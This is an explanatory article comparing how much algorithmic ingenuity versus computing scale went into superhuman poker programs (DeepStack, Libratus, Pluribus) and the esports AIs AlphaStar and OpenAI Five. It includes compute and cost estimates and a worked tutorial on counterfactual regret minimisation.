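# Algorithmic insight versus brute-force scale in superhuman poker and esports AI

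## Five programs, their results and the terms needed to compare them

In poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2, players act without seeing everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards or an army on a hidden part of the map. Between late 2016 and 2019, five programs reached professional level in these games. DeepStack, from a Canadian and Czech university team, and Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player poker. Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played the six-player game. DeepMind, Google's AI company, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2.

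The programs needed very different amounts of computing. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) puts the cost of computing Pluribus's core strategy at about $144 of rented cloud time. OpenAI Five trained for ten months. At the peak, 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) worked only on updating its neural network, while other machines played the games it learned from (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

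Progress was fast in both poker and esports. In 2015 a team of professionals comfortably beat the poker program Claudico; in January 2017 Libratus beat four specialists by a larger margin. Before AlphaStar, no StarCraft program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. Such rapid progress from amateur to top human level could have come from better ideas or from more computing. Berner and colleagues credit scale, while Brown and Sandholm credit a carefully built combination of self-play and search. The difference in computing costs alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the poker and esports teams used different methods on different games.

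### The three games

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five public cards in stages of three, one and one. Players bet before the public cards appear and again after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise, and in the no-limit game a raise can be any amount up to all the player's chips. The two-player no-limit game, known as heads-up no-limit, has more than 10^160 decision points, which *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) compares to the size of Go.

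StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually played one against one. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and scouts the enemy. A player who loses every building loses the game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues count roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step of a game that takes about ten minutes.

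In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete to destroy a structure in the other team's base, and each player controls one hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game, whereas a chess game usually lasts 80 moves. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

### Hidden information and equilibrium

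Rock-paper-scissors illustrates most of the terms. If Player 1 chooses first and hides the choice, Player 2 must answer without knowing which of three situations the game is in. Those three situations form an information set, which is a set of game states that a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. A game in which players cannot always tell the possible states apart is an imperfect-information game. Chess is a perfect-information game because both players see the whole board. In heads-up (two-player) hold'em, before any public card appears, the opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards, and a player has to use the same strategy against all of them.

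A strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, suppose a player chooses the three actions with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, and a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An opponent who knows these probabilities scores an average of *s* − *p* by playing Rock, *r* − *s* by playing Paper and *p* − *r* by playing Scissors. The largest of these three values is the strategy's exploitability, the average amount a worst-case opponent wins. Always playing Rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing Rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each reduces it to 1/4, because Paper then scores 1/2 − 1/4. The three values add up to zero, so the largest can be zero only if all three are, which requires *r* = *p* = *s* = 1/3.

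In rock-paper-scissors, when both players choose each action a third of the time, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game (one player's winnings are the other's losses), an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, and a player who uses it cannot lose on average so long as the players alternate seats. In rock-paper-scissors such a player cannot win on average either. In poker they can, because opponents make mistakes that cost them money even against someone who doesn't try to read them. This is why the poker teams looked for equilibria. Pluribus, for instance, plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents' habits.

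The guarantee fails with three or more independent players. Each may compute an equilibrium, but if they compute different ones, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore set a practical goal for Pluribus, which was to beat elite humans consistently. Dota 2 has ten players but is closer in theory to a two-player game, because teammates share one objective.

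### Learning by self-play and searching during play

All these programs became strong largely through self-play, which means playing against current or past copies of themselves. DeepStack is a partial exception, because its designers trained its neural networks on randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved. The esports programs learned by policy gradient, a method for training a neural network called the policy. The policy takes in what the player has observed and produces a probability for each action, and training makes actions that lead to better results more likely.

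Naive self-play can go round in circles in rock-paper-scissors. If the current copy favours Rock, Paper wins more often and the updates push towards Paper. Scissors then becomes the best choice, and then Rock again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses this example to explain why an agent can keep beating its latest self without getting better overall. One remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions. Vinyals and colleagues note that this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they found that StarCraft needed more. The poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better than its past play. CFR's average strategy has the same convergence guarantee, which the training methods of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five lack.

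A program can also use test-time search, which is extra computation during the game to improve the current decision. A chess program looks some moves ahead, estimates the value of each resulting position and picks the best line. Brown and Sandholm show why this method fails when information is hidden. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if Player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes that Player 2 will play each action a third of the time, all three actions appear to be worth zero. The search may then choose Rock every time, and Player 2 can win every time by switching to Paper.

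The error is to treat each position's value as fixed, when it depends on how often the player would have acted differently. In poker, if a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone folds. A search has to compute a strategy for every hand the player might hold, including the hands to bluff with. All three poker programs do some version of this. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are model-free, meaning they learned only from played games and act directly on the network's output, without planning ahead.

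### The results, and what "superhuman" means in each

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/game). The big blind is a forced bet made before the cards are dealt. Professionals regard 50 mbb/game as a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand in a two-player game would lose 750 mbb/game. Luck affects the results of short matches more than skill does, so the DeepStack and Pluribus teams used AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the effect of chance without biasing the estimated win rate.

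| Program | Game | Human opponents | Headline result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack (2016) | Heads-up no-limit hold'em | 33 professionals | Won 492 mbb/game over 44,852 hands |
| Libratus (2017) | Heads-up no-limit hold'em | Four heads-up specialists | Won 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit hold'em | 13 professionals, five at a time | Won 48 mbb/game over 10,000 hands |
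| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, one against one | Players on the public European server | Grandmaster rating, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 with some heroes and items excluded | World champions OG, then 3,193 public teams | Beat OG 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games |

DeepStack had the largest margin of the three poker programs, but the weakest opponents. Moravčík and colleagues recruited the players through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Only 11 finished. DeepStack beat them by an estimated 394 mbb/game, and its win was statistically significant against ten of them. Across all the players, adjusting for luck changes its margin only from 492 to 486 mbb/game, so it was clearly better than this pool. But the players did not specialize in the two-player game, as Brown and Sandholm point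 out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). Although they had a rival program to promote, the objection is fair. The DeepStack paper's title calls the program "expert-level", which seems about right.

Libratus has the best claim to be called superhuman. Its opponents (Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou) played this form of poker professionally, and part of a $200,000 prize pool depended on how well each did. They had 20 days to look for weaknesses, although Libratus was also filling gaps in its strategy overnight, and all four lost. If the hands count as independent, chance would produce a margin that large in about 2 of every 10,000 such matches.

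The evidence for Pluribus is thinner. Every participant had won more than $1 million at poker, and each kept the same alias throughout so the others could study their habits. But Pluribus's margin of 48 mbb/game had a standard error of 25, which is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028) but leaves open whether the true edge was large or quite small. In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost at a combined rate of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15. Ferguson's loss alone was not statistically significant. "Superhuman" here means profitable against elite professionals, in a game where no theorem guarantees that the strategy is unbeatable.

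In December 2018 a preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five against each. Unlike a human player, it did not have to move a camera around the map. It also had looser limits on its speed, and TLO was playing an unfamiliar race. In January 2019 MaNa won a live game against a version that had to use a camera, exploiting the program's poor handling of units, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

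For the published test, DeepMind tightened the limits and entered AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public server. The final version won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked players, as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019) reported, and its ratings ranged from 5,835 as Zerg to 6,275 as Protoss. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating formula on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's best. The published result therefore places AlphaStar among the professionals but does not show it beating the best of them. The team also acknowledges that, because the games were anonymous, the test did not measure how AlphaStar would fare against people who could play it repeatedly and learn its habits.

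Outside experts disagreed about AlphaStar's strength. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University called it "essentially" superhuman, while Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland thought it "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". In exhibition games outside the published test, a newer version won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, who was playing without his usual equipment. Another player at the same event beat it in seven of ten games.

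OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in a best-of-three match, but two games are a small sample. The public trial that followed, over four days in April 2019, provided thousands more. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, which is reasonable because people often quit when they are losing. Excluding those games hardly changes the win rate, which is still 99.0% (4,075 wins in 4,117 games). The 42 losses, to 29 teams, are more informative, because a program can beat the champions and still have weaknesses that a patient opponent could find.

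Brown and Sandholm (2019) wrote that people had learned to beat both esports programs as they gained experience against them. They suggested that the cause might be training methods that are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They wrote this before AlphaStar's test on the public server, so the remark can apply only to the earlier version of AlphaStar. The explanation is plausible for two-player zero-sum games, but it does not distinguish Pluribus from the esports programs, since Pluribus has no such guarantee in six-player poker either. Pluribus's win rate was fairly steady across its 10,000 hands, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness in the 12 days of play.

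## How much computing each program used

The teams reported their computing in different units. The poker teams counted core-hours (one processor core working for one hour) or the number of poker situations solved. DeepMind counted tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, and OpenAI counted petaflop/s-days. The table converts these figures into floating-point operations (FLOP) and into dollars at cloud rental prices. A dash means there was no usable basis for a figure.

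| Program | Training hardware | Duration | Reported total | Estimated FLOP | Rough cost | Computing during play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack | 20 processors | – | 11 million solved situations | 1.4 × 10^19 | – | One GPU |
| Libratus | Supercomputer, about 10,000 cores on average | Two months | 15 million core-hours | 5 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^21 | $174,000 | 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus | One 64-core server | 8 days | 12,400 core-hours | 4 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^18 | $144 | 28 cores |
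| AlphaStar | 384 TPU devices and about 50,000 cores | 44 days | 12 agents with 32 TPUs each | 1 to 3 × 10^23 | $3.9 million | One consumer GPU |
| OpenAI Five | 512 to 1,536 GPUs for updates, plus machines running games | 180 days over ten months | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days | 6.7 × 10^22 | $4–13 million | Five copies of one network |

The FLOP figures for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are fairly reliable, but those for Libratus and Pluribus could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Among the dollar figures, Pluribus's is the most reliable and OpenAI Five's the least.

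### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research institute's database of AI models, describes the usual way to estimate FLOP from hardware. The method is to multiply the time the chips ran by their peak speed and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the program achieved. Utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs.

AlphaStar trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 TPUs of the third generation. "TPU" can mean a single chip or a device holding four chips with eight cores in all, and the choice changes the answer fourfold. The paper's description of the equipment settles the matter. According to Vinyals and colleagues, each agent had 16 eight-core devices choosing actions in games and a 128-core learner updating the network. That makes 256 cores, or 32 devices of eight cores. Each device has a peak speed of 420 teraFLOP/s (420 × 10^12 operations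 a second), and 44 days is 3.8 million seconds. At 33% utilisation:

384 devices × 420 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 3.8 × 10^6 s × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Utilisation is the main uncertainty. The typical range of 30–50% gives 1.8 to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and full utilisation would give 6.1 × 10^23. Epoch AI lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10^23, which implies about 18% utilisation on the same hardware. That is plausible because half the TPUs were choosing actions for games in progress, which often leaves a chip partly idle. Multiplying by the almost 900 players in AlphaStar's league instead of by 12 would cause a much larger error, because most of those players were frozen copies that took no further training.

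OpenAI Five needs less guesswork, because Berner and colleagues reported operations directly. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second kept up for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP:

770 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The reported error of ± 50 gives a range of 6.2 to 7.1 × 10^22. Epoch AI also lists 6.7 × 10^22, but its figure is probably based on the same report, so it is not independent support.

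The description of the network allows a better check. It had about 159 million parameters, most of them in a part that uses each parameter once per decision. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, learning from one decision then takes about six operations per parameter. The program learned from roughly a million time steps a second, with five heroes acting in each:

6 × 159 × 10^6 × 5 × 10^6 ≈ 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

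Spread over 180 days, the reported total comes to 4.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to this count. The count covers only the learning updates, so the reported total may well leave out the separate GPUs that chose actions during the training games. The same check would not work for AlphaStar, because its network applies the same parameters to every visible unit.

FLOP counts also leave out the games themselves, which ran on ordinary processors. AlphaStar shows how large this omission can be. For each agent, DeepMind ran 16,000 StarCraft matches at a time on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each:

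12 agents × 150 × 28 cores × 1,056 hours ≈ 53 million core-hours

That is more than three times Libratus's whole reported total, and it went only on running the game.

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* estimated AlphaStar's TPU cost at $3,244,032, based on the $8 an hour that Google then charged for one TPU device. Running the games adds about $620,000 at the price of Pluribus's server, which was 1.16 cents per core-hour ($144 ÷ 12,400). An outsider might therefore have paid $3.9 million in total. DeepMind's own cost was surely lower, because it belongs to the company that makes the chips.

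OpenAI Five's cost depends on more assumptions. Updates used 512 to 1,536 GPUs over the 180 days, or 2.2 to 6.6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.2–6.6 million at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour. Each game ran at half speed and produced about 7.5 time steps a second, counting both teams. If the program used each step once, a million steps a second required about 130,000 simultaneous games. Running four games per core, roughly as AlphaStar did with its StarCraft matches, would cost about $1.8 million at Pluribus's rate, and running one per core would cost about $6.7 million. Games and updates together come to the $4–13 million in the table, which excludes the GPUs that chose the actions. OpenAI Five may therefore have cost more than AlphaStar while using fewer FLOP.

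### Libratus, Pluribus and DeepStack

Pluribus trained on 64 cores for eight days, which comes to 12,288 core-hours, close to the reported 12,400. Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost at $144 using spot rates, the discounted price of spare cloud capacity. Training used less than 512 GB of memory.

Libratus used much more computing, around 15 million core-hours to develop its strategies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, whose Bridges machine ran both programs, gives the same total, used over two months. That is equivalent to about 10,000 cores running day and night.

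The table uses 15 million core-hours for Libratus, the figure given by two institutions close to the project. Communications of the ACM gives about 25 million, including the match and the overnight repairs to the program's strategy. The match explains little of the difference, because the 1,400 cores used for play would have used only 0.7 million core-hours even if they had run nonstop for all 20 days. The overnight repairs would have had to use the other 9.3 million, which would take about 19,000 cores running nonstop, nearly twice the average during the two months of preparation. The higher figure may include earlier development work, or it may be imprecise.

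Converting these core-hours into FLOP is much harder than converting TPU time. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is the work that a chip's peak speed measures. By contrast, at each decision point CFR fetches the stored regrets from memory, turns them into probabilities with a few additions and a division, picks an action at random and moves on to another decision point, whose data may be in a distant part of memory. The core spends much of its time waiting for data, following branches and comparing numbers, none of which counts as floating-point work.

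The peak speed of the processor sets an upper bound. Pluribus played on two Intel Haswell processors, according to the commentary *Let’s Read*. A core of that type runs at 2.3 billion cycles a second and can complete at most 32 single-precision operations per cycle, or about 74 billion a second. If all the training cores were similar and never fell below that speed, then:

- Libratus: 15 million × 3,600 s × 74 × 10^9 ≈ 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP
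- Pluribus: 12,400 × 3,600 s × 74 × 10^9 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP

No CFR program comes near this rate. A more plausible lower figure is one billion useful operations a second, or roughly one every two cycles, which gives 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP for Libratus and 4.5 × 10^16 for Pluribus. The upper figures are 74 times the lower ones, and choosing between them is mostly a matter of judgement.

Epoch AI's entries fall inside these ranges, at 5.5 × 10^20 operations for Libratus and 6.6 × 10^16 for Pluribus. Core-hours are a better unit for comparing the two programs, though. According to the entries, Libratus used about 8,300 times as much computing as Pluribus, but it used only about 1,200 times as many core-hours. The entries therefore imply that each of Libratus's cores ran about seven times as fast, at some 10 billion operations a second compared with 1.5 billion for Pluribus. That difference is hard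 to believe, because both programs came from the same researchers and relied on versions of the same algorithm.

DeepStack's computing went mainly into making training examples. Moravčík and colleagues generated 10 million random situations with four public cards showing, solved each one, and trained a network to predict the solutions. They used that network to help solve another million situations with three public cards showing, then trained a second network on those. Epoch AI lists 20 processors and 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP but doesn't explain how it got these figures. The conversion problem with Libratus also applies to DeepStack's solving, though not to its network training. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepStack used more computing than Pluribus and less than Libratus.

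Libratus would cost about $174,000 at Pluribus's price per core-hour, or $290,000 using the higher count of core-hours. Libratus cost about 1,200 times as much as Pluribus, while AlphaStar cost only about 22 times as much as Libratus. The 22-fold gap may be overstated, because AlphaStar's TPUs are priced at the full list rate and Libratus's cores at a discount. Pluribus is therefore a better example than Libratus of a clever algorithm that needs little computing, though people sometimes cite the poker programs as a group. Its new search method, which looks only a few moves ahead, made it far cheaper than its predecessor. Few people would call AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for Go, a low-compute project, and Epoch AI's database puts Libratus close to it, at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

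### What the totals leave out

These totals cover only the computing that produced each finished program, not the whole research project. OpenAI Five's run lasted 296 days but contained only 180 days of training, because the team sometimes restarted it or went back to an earlier version. If the machines had worked at the same average rate throughout, the total would rise by about two-thirds, to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is an upper limit for this run, since some of the machines probably stood idle. The team also tried other learning algorithms early in the project and made many unsuccessful attempts to transfer the trained network to changed versions of the game. Epoch AI's database separately lists OpenAI's 2017 program for one-against-one Dota, at 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP (less than 1% of the main run), and a smaller second run of OpenAI Five, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

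AlphaStar's 44 days of training likewise exclude the version that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018. Bit-tech reported that DeepMind trained that version's league of agents for 14 days, with 16 TPUs per agent. It is unclear how many agents trained at the same time, so the total can't be calculated reliably. The team also ran experiments with individual parts of the method removed, limiting each to 10^10 steps. At the learner's speed of 50,000 steps a second, each agent in the main run processed about 1.9 × 10^11 steps, so an experiment with a single agent used around 5% of the compute needed to train one agent in the main run. Two dozen such experiments would add roughly a tenth to AlphaStar's total. Discarded designs and failed runs could add much more, but there is no record to estimate them from.

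Before league training began, AlphaStar learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and then from another 16,000 games won by very strong players. The 44 days exclude the computing for this stage, which was probably small by comparison. The games were the more valuable input. At ten minutes each, they represent about 18 years of continuous play between two people, and DeepMind got them free from a public dataset. Pluribus used no human games, so comparing FLOP alone leaves out AlphaStar's reliance on human play.

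The poker totals are also incomplete. Pluribus's $144 covers one computation of its blueprint, the strategy for the whole game that it prepares in advance. It excludes the test runs that must have come first and the years of work on Libratus and earlier programs, from which the researchers learned which methods to use. The same researchers had also built and scrapped Claudico, and the reported total for Libratus does not appear to include it.

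Computing during play matters more for the poker programs, because they search while they play. Libratus used 50 nodes of the supercomputer, with 1,400 cores in total. Pluribus used 28 cores and less than 128 GB of memory. *Let's Read* priced the two processors and the memory at about $1,750. Running for all 12 days of Pluribus's main experiment, that hardware would have used at most about 8,100 core-hours, or two-thirds as many as the blueprint took. The $144 may therefore leave out a sizeable share of the computing Pluribus needed to beat the professionals, although that share would cost less than $100. DeepStack used a single gaming graphics card, a GTX 1080, and solved each decision in under five seconds.

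The esports programs needed very little computing to play compared with training. AlphaStar played on one high-end consumer GPU. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions a game for each of five heroes, and each decision took about two operations per parameter. All 7,257 games of its public trial therefore needed roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 1% of the training total. Someone with the trained networks could have run them cheaply, but retraining them would have taken millions of dollars of computing.

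### Beside a frontier language model

In Epoch AI's database, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used more computing than any other AI system up to the end of 2019. AlphaStar's figure is nearly 60 times that of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from February 2019. GPT-3 overtook AlphaStar in May 2020, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 2,500 times AlphaStar's total at 33% utilisation and 7,500 times OpenAI Five's. It is also more than 100,000 times the upper bound for Libratus and 150 million times the upper bound for Pluribus.

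Spending has grown on a similar scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That figure includes much besides training, such as answering users' requests. At that rate, Anthropic would spend AlphaStar's $3.9 million in less than an hour, Libratus's $174,000 in a little over two minutes and Pluribus's $144 in about a tenth of a second.

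## Computing a near-unbeatable poker strategy by minimising regret

Libratus and Pluribus ran CFR before play to compute their blueprints, and DeepStack used it to solve its training examples. CFR extends regret matching, a procedure for repeated games that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000.

### Regret matching

After each round, the player calculates the regret for every other action, which is how much better or worse it would have done against the opponent's actual move. The player adds these regrets to running totals and, in the next round, chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. The table shows this method for rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Its first two rounds come from a worked example in Neller and Lanctot's *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2013).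 Each group of three numbers refers to Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order.

| Round | Player | Opponent | New regrets | Running totals | Probabilities for next round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In round 1 the player loses with Rock. Paper would have tied, which is one point better, and Scissors would have won, which is two points better. After round 3 the regret totals are equal, which gives the equilibrium strategy, but any result in round 4 will make them unequal again. The strategy for a single round keeps changing, but if both players use regret matching, each player's average strategy over all rounds settles at a third for each action.

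An opponent who knew the totals could predict the player's bias in each round and exploit it. That doesn't matter in self-play, where the rounds are only a way of computing the average.

### From one decision to a whole game

A hand of poker contains many decisions, and a choice at one affects how often the others arise. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), showed that a program can still run regret matching separately at every information set, provided it measures regret in the right way. Their measure starts from the counterfactual value of an information set *I*:

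*v*(*I*) = sum over the states *h* in *I* of π(*h*) × *u*(*h*)

Here *u*(*h*) is the player's expected payoff from state *h* if everyone follows their current strategy. The weight π(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to *h*, assuming the player always tries to get there. If the weight included the player's own choices, a decision the player currently avoids would have a weight of zero, and the program would never learn how to handle it.

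Let *v*(*I*, *a*) be the same value if the player always chooses action *a* at *I*. The counterfactual regret for *a* after *T* iterations is the sum of the differences so far:

*R*(*I*, *a*) = sum over iterations 1 to *T* of [*v*(*I*, *a*) − *v*(*I*)]

On the next iteration, the probability of choosing *a* is its regret divided by the sum of all the positive regrets at *I*. Actions with negative regret get a probability of zero. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses an action at random.

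Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. Reducing each of these therefore reduces the total. Their bound on a player's average regret per iteration is

Δ × *N* × √*A* / √*T*

where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, *N* is the number of the player's information sets and *A* is the largest number of actions at any of them. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of *T*, halving it takes four times as many iterations.

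Low regret leads to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game because the players' payoffs cancel. Suppose both players have an average regret below ε, and Player 1 has won an average of *w* per iteration. Player 1's best fixed strategy would have won less than *w* + ε against Player 2's average strategy. Player 2 has won −*w*, so Player 2's best fixed strategy would have won less than −*w* + ε against Player 1's average strategy. These two limits add up to 2ε, whatever *w* is, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy. The average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium as ε approaches zero.

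### A bluff in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Starting with Player 1, they take turns to pass or bet one more chip. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot, and after two passes or two bets the higher card wins.

Suppose Player 1 holds the 1 and acts first. The 1 loses every showdown, so any bet is a bluff. The information set contains two states, because Player 2 may hold the 2 or the 3. Each deal has a probability of 1/6, so the weights add up to 1/3.

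On iteration 1, both players choose every action half the time:

- If Player 1 bets, Player 2 gives up half the time (+1) and calls half the time (−2), so betting averages −0.5.
- If Player 1 passes, half the time Player 2 also passes and wins one chip. Otherwise Player 2 bets, and Player 1 either gives up (−1) or calls (−2). Passing averages −1.25.

Mixing the two actions equally averages −0.875, so betting does 0.375 better than the mixture and passing does 0.375 worse. Multiplying these differences by the weight of 1/3 gives regrets of +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing, so Player 1 bluffs every time on iteration 2.

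By then the same calculation at Player 2's information sets has changed Player 2's strategy too. Player 2 calls every bet when holding the 2 or the 3, so the bluff loses two chips. Passing would have lost only one, because Player 1 now folds whenever Player 2 bets. The regret for passing rises by 1 × 1/3 to 5/24, while the regret for betting stays at 3/24. On iteration 3, Player 1 bluffs with probability 3/8.

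In two updates, the algorithm has gone from random play to constant bluffing and then to occasional bluffing, using only the rules of the game. It hasn't yet reached equilibrium, where Player 1 bluffs with the 1 at most a third of the time. In practice, the rest takes far fewer iterations than the theoretical bound suggests. For Kuhn poker (Δ = 4, *N* = 6, *A* = 2), the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.01 chips only after about 11.5 million iterations. It also allows the number of iterations to grow with the square of the number of information sets, but in their hold'em experiments Zinkevich and colleagues found that it grew only in proportion to the number of sets.

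### Cutting the work

Plain CFR visits every state of the game on every iteration, which is impractical in a game the size of hold'em. Zinkevich and colleagues were already avoiding this in 2007 by drawing one random set of cards per iteration. Their simplified version of limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, had 1.65 trillion states, and each iteration visited only 18,496 of them. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, but its exploitability within the simplified game was already below 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

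In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues extended sampling to the players' actions. In external sampling, the program tries all of one player's actions but draws a single random action for the opponent and for chance. In outcome sampling, it follows only one complete play of the game. Both methods correct for the branches they skip, so their regret estimates are correct on average. The estimates are noisier and the program needs more iterations, but each iteration takes much less computation. In a version of the bidding game Goofspiel, a full iteration took 110 seconds and an external-sampling iteration took 0.15 seconds. Both sampling methods reached a set accuracy after visiting a few million states, compared with 2.5 billion for plain CFR. The gain depends on the game. In a form of noughts and crosses with hidden moves,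 outcome sampling did worse than plain CFR. Libratus and Pluribus both used external sampling for their blueprints.

CFR+ still visits the whole game but needs fewer iterations. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a hobbyist named Oskari Tammelin discovered it. In plain CFR, an action that does badly early on can build up a large negative total, and the program won't try it again until later gains cancel that total. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each iteration, so the action can return as soon as it does well. It also updates the players in turn and gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy. In *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), Tammelin measured a more than tenfold cut in iterations in a one-card poker game and a similar gain in part of no-limit hold'em. The best known bound for CFR+ is twice as high as the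 one for CFR, so theory did not predict this gain.

CFR+ made it possible to solve heads-up limit hold'em almost exactly, without grouping different hands together. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the game has more than 10^14 information sets and that the computation took 68 days on 4,800 processors. Even with a tenfold better algorithm, the solution required a large cluster and about 7.8 million processor-hours, for a game vastly smaller than the no-limit version.

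A random first iteration slows both CFR and CFR+. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) illustrates this with a choice between actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. A random choice averages about −333,333, so the first iteration gives the two reasonable actions almost identical regrets of about 333,333. Each later iteration changes those totals by at most one point, and CFR+ takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action. Linear CFR weights iteration *t* by *t*, so early mistakes count for less over time, and it needs only 970 iterations.

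The example is extreme. In tests on four hold'em endgames and a small Goofspiel game, linear CFR did best where a single mistake could lose a lot, and it fell behind CFR+ in long runs. A more flexible version, discounted CFR, shrinks positive and negative regrets at different rates. It matched or beat CFR+ in every test, usually by a factor of two or three.

Linear CFR has another advantage for computing a blueprint: it works well with sampling, while the changes in CFR+ don't help when sampling is used. Pluribus used linear weighting for the first 400 minutes of its eight-day run. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, suspect that this made the blueprint converge about three times as fast, but that figure comes from experiments on parts of the two-player game.

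Pruning saves time by skipping bad actions. Suppose an action has a regret of −1,000 and no iteration can change that by more than 1. The player can't choose the action again for at least 1,000 iterations, so the program can skip that branch until then. It then makes a single pass to find the best reply to the opponent's average strategy over the skipped iterations, and treats that reply as what the player did in all of them. An older form of pruning skipped a player's updates only in parts of the game the opponent's strategy never reached. Brown and Sandholm's *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games* (2015) found the new method more than ten times as fast as the old one, with larger gains in larger games. Their later paper, *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning*, reported that pruning also reduced memory use by a factor of seven in experiments.

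The gains in the poker programs were smaller. Libratus skipped unpromising actions at random, which made its sampling about three times as fast. Pluribus ignored actions with extremely negative regret on 95% of iterations, except in the last betting round or when the action would end the hand. Brown and Sandholm suspect that their changes to Libratus's method brought another factor of two.

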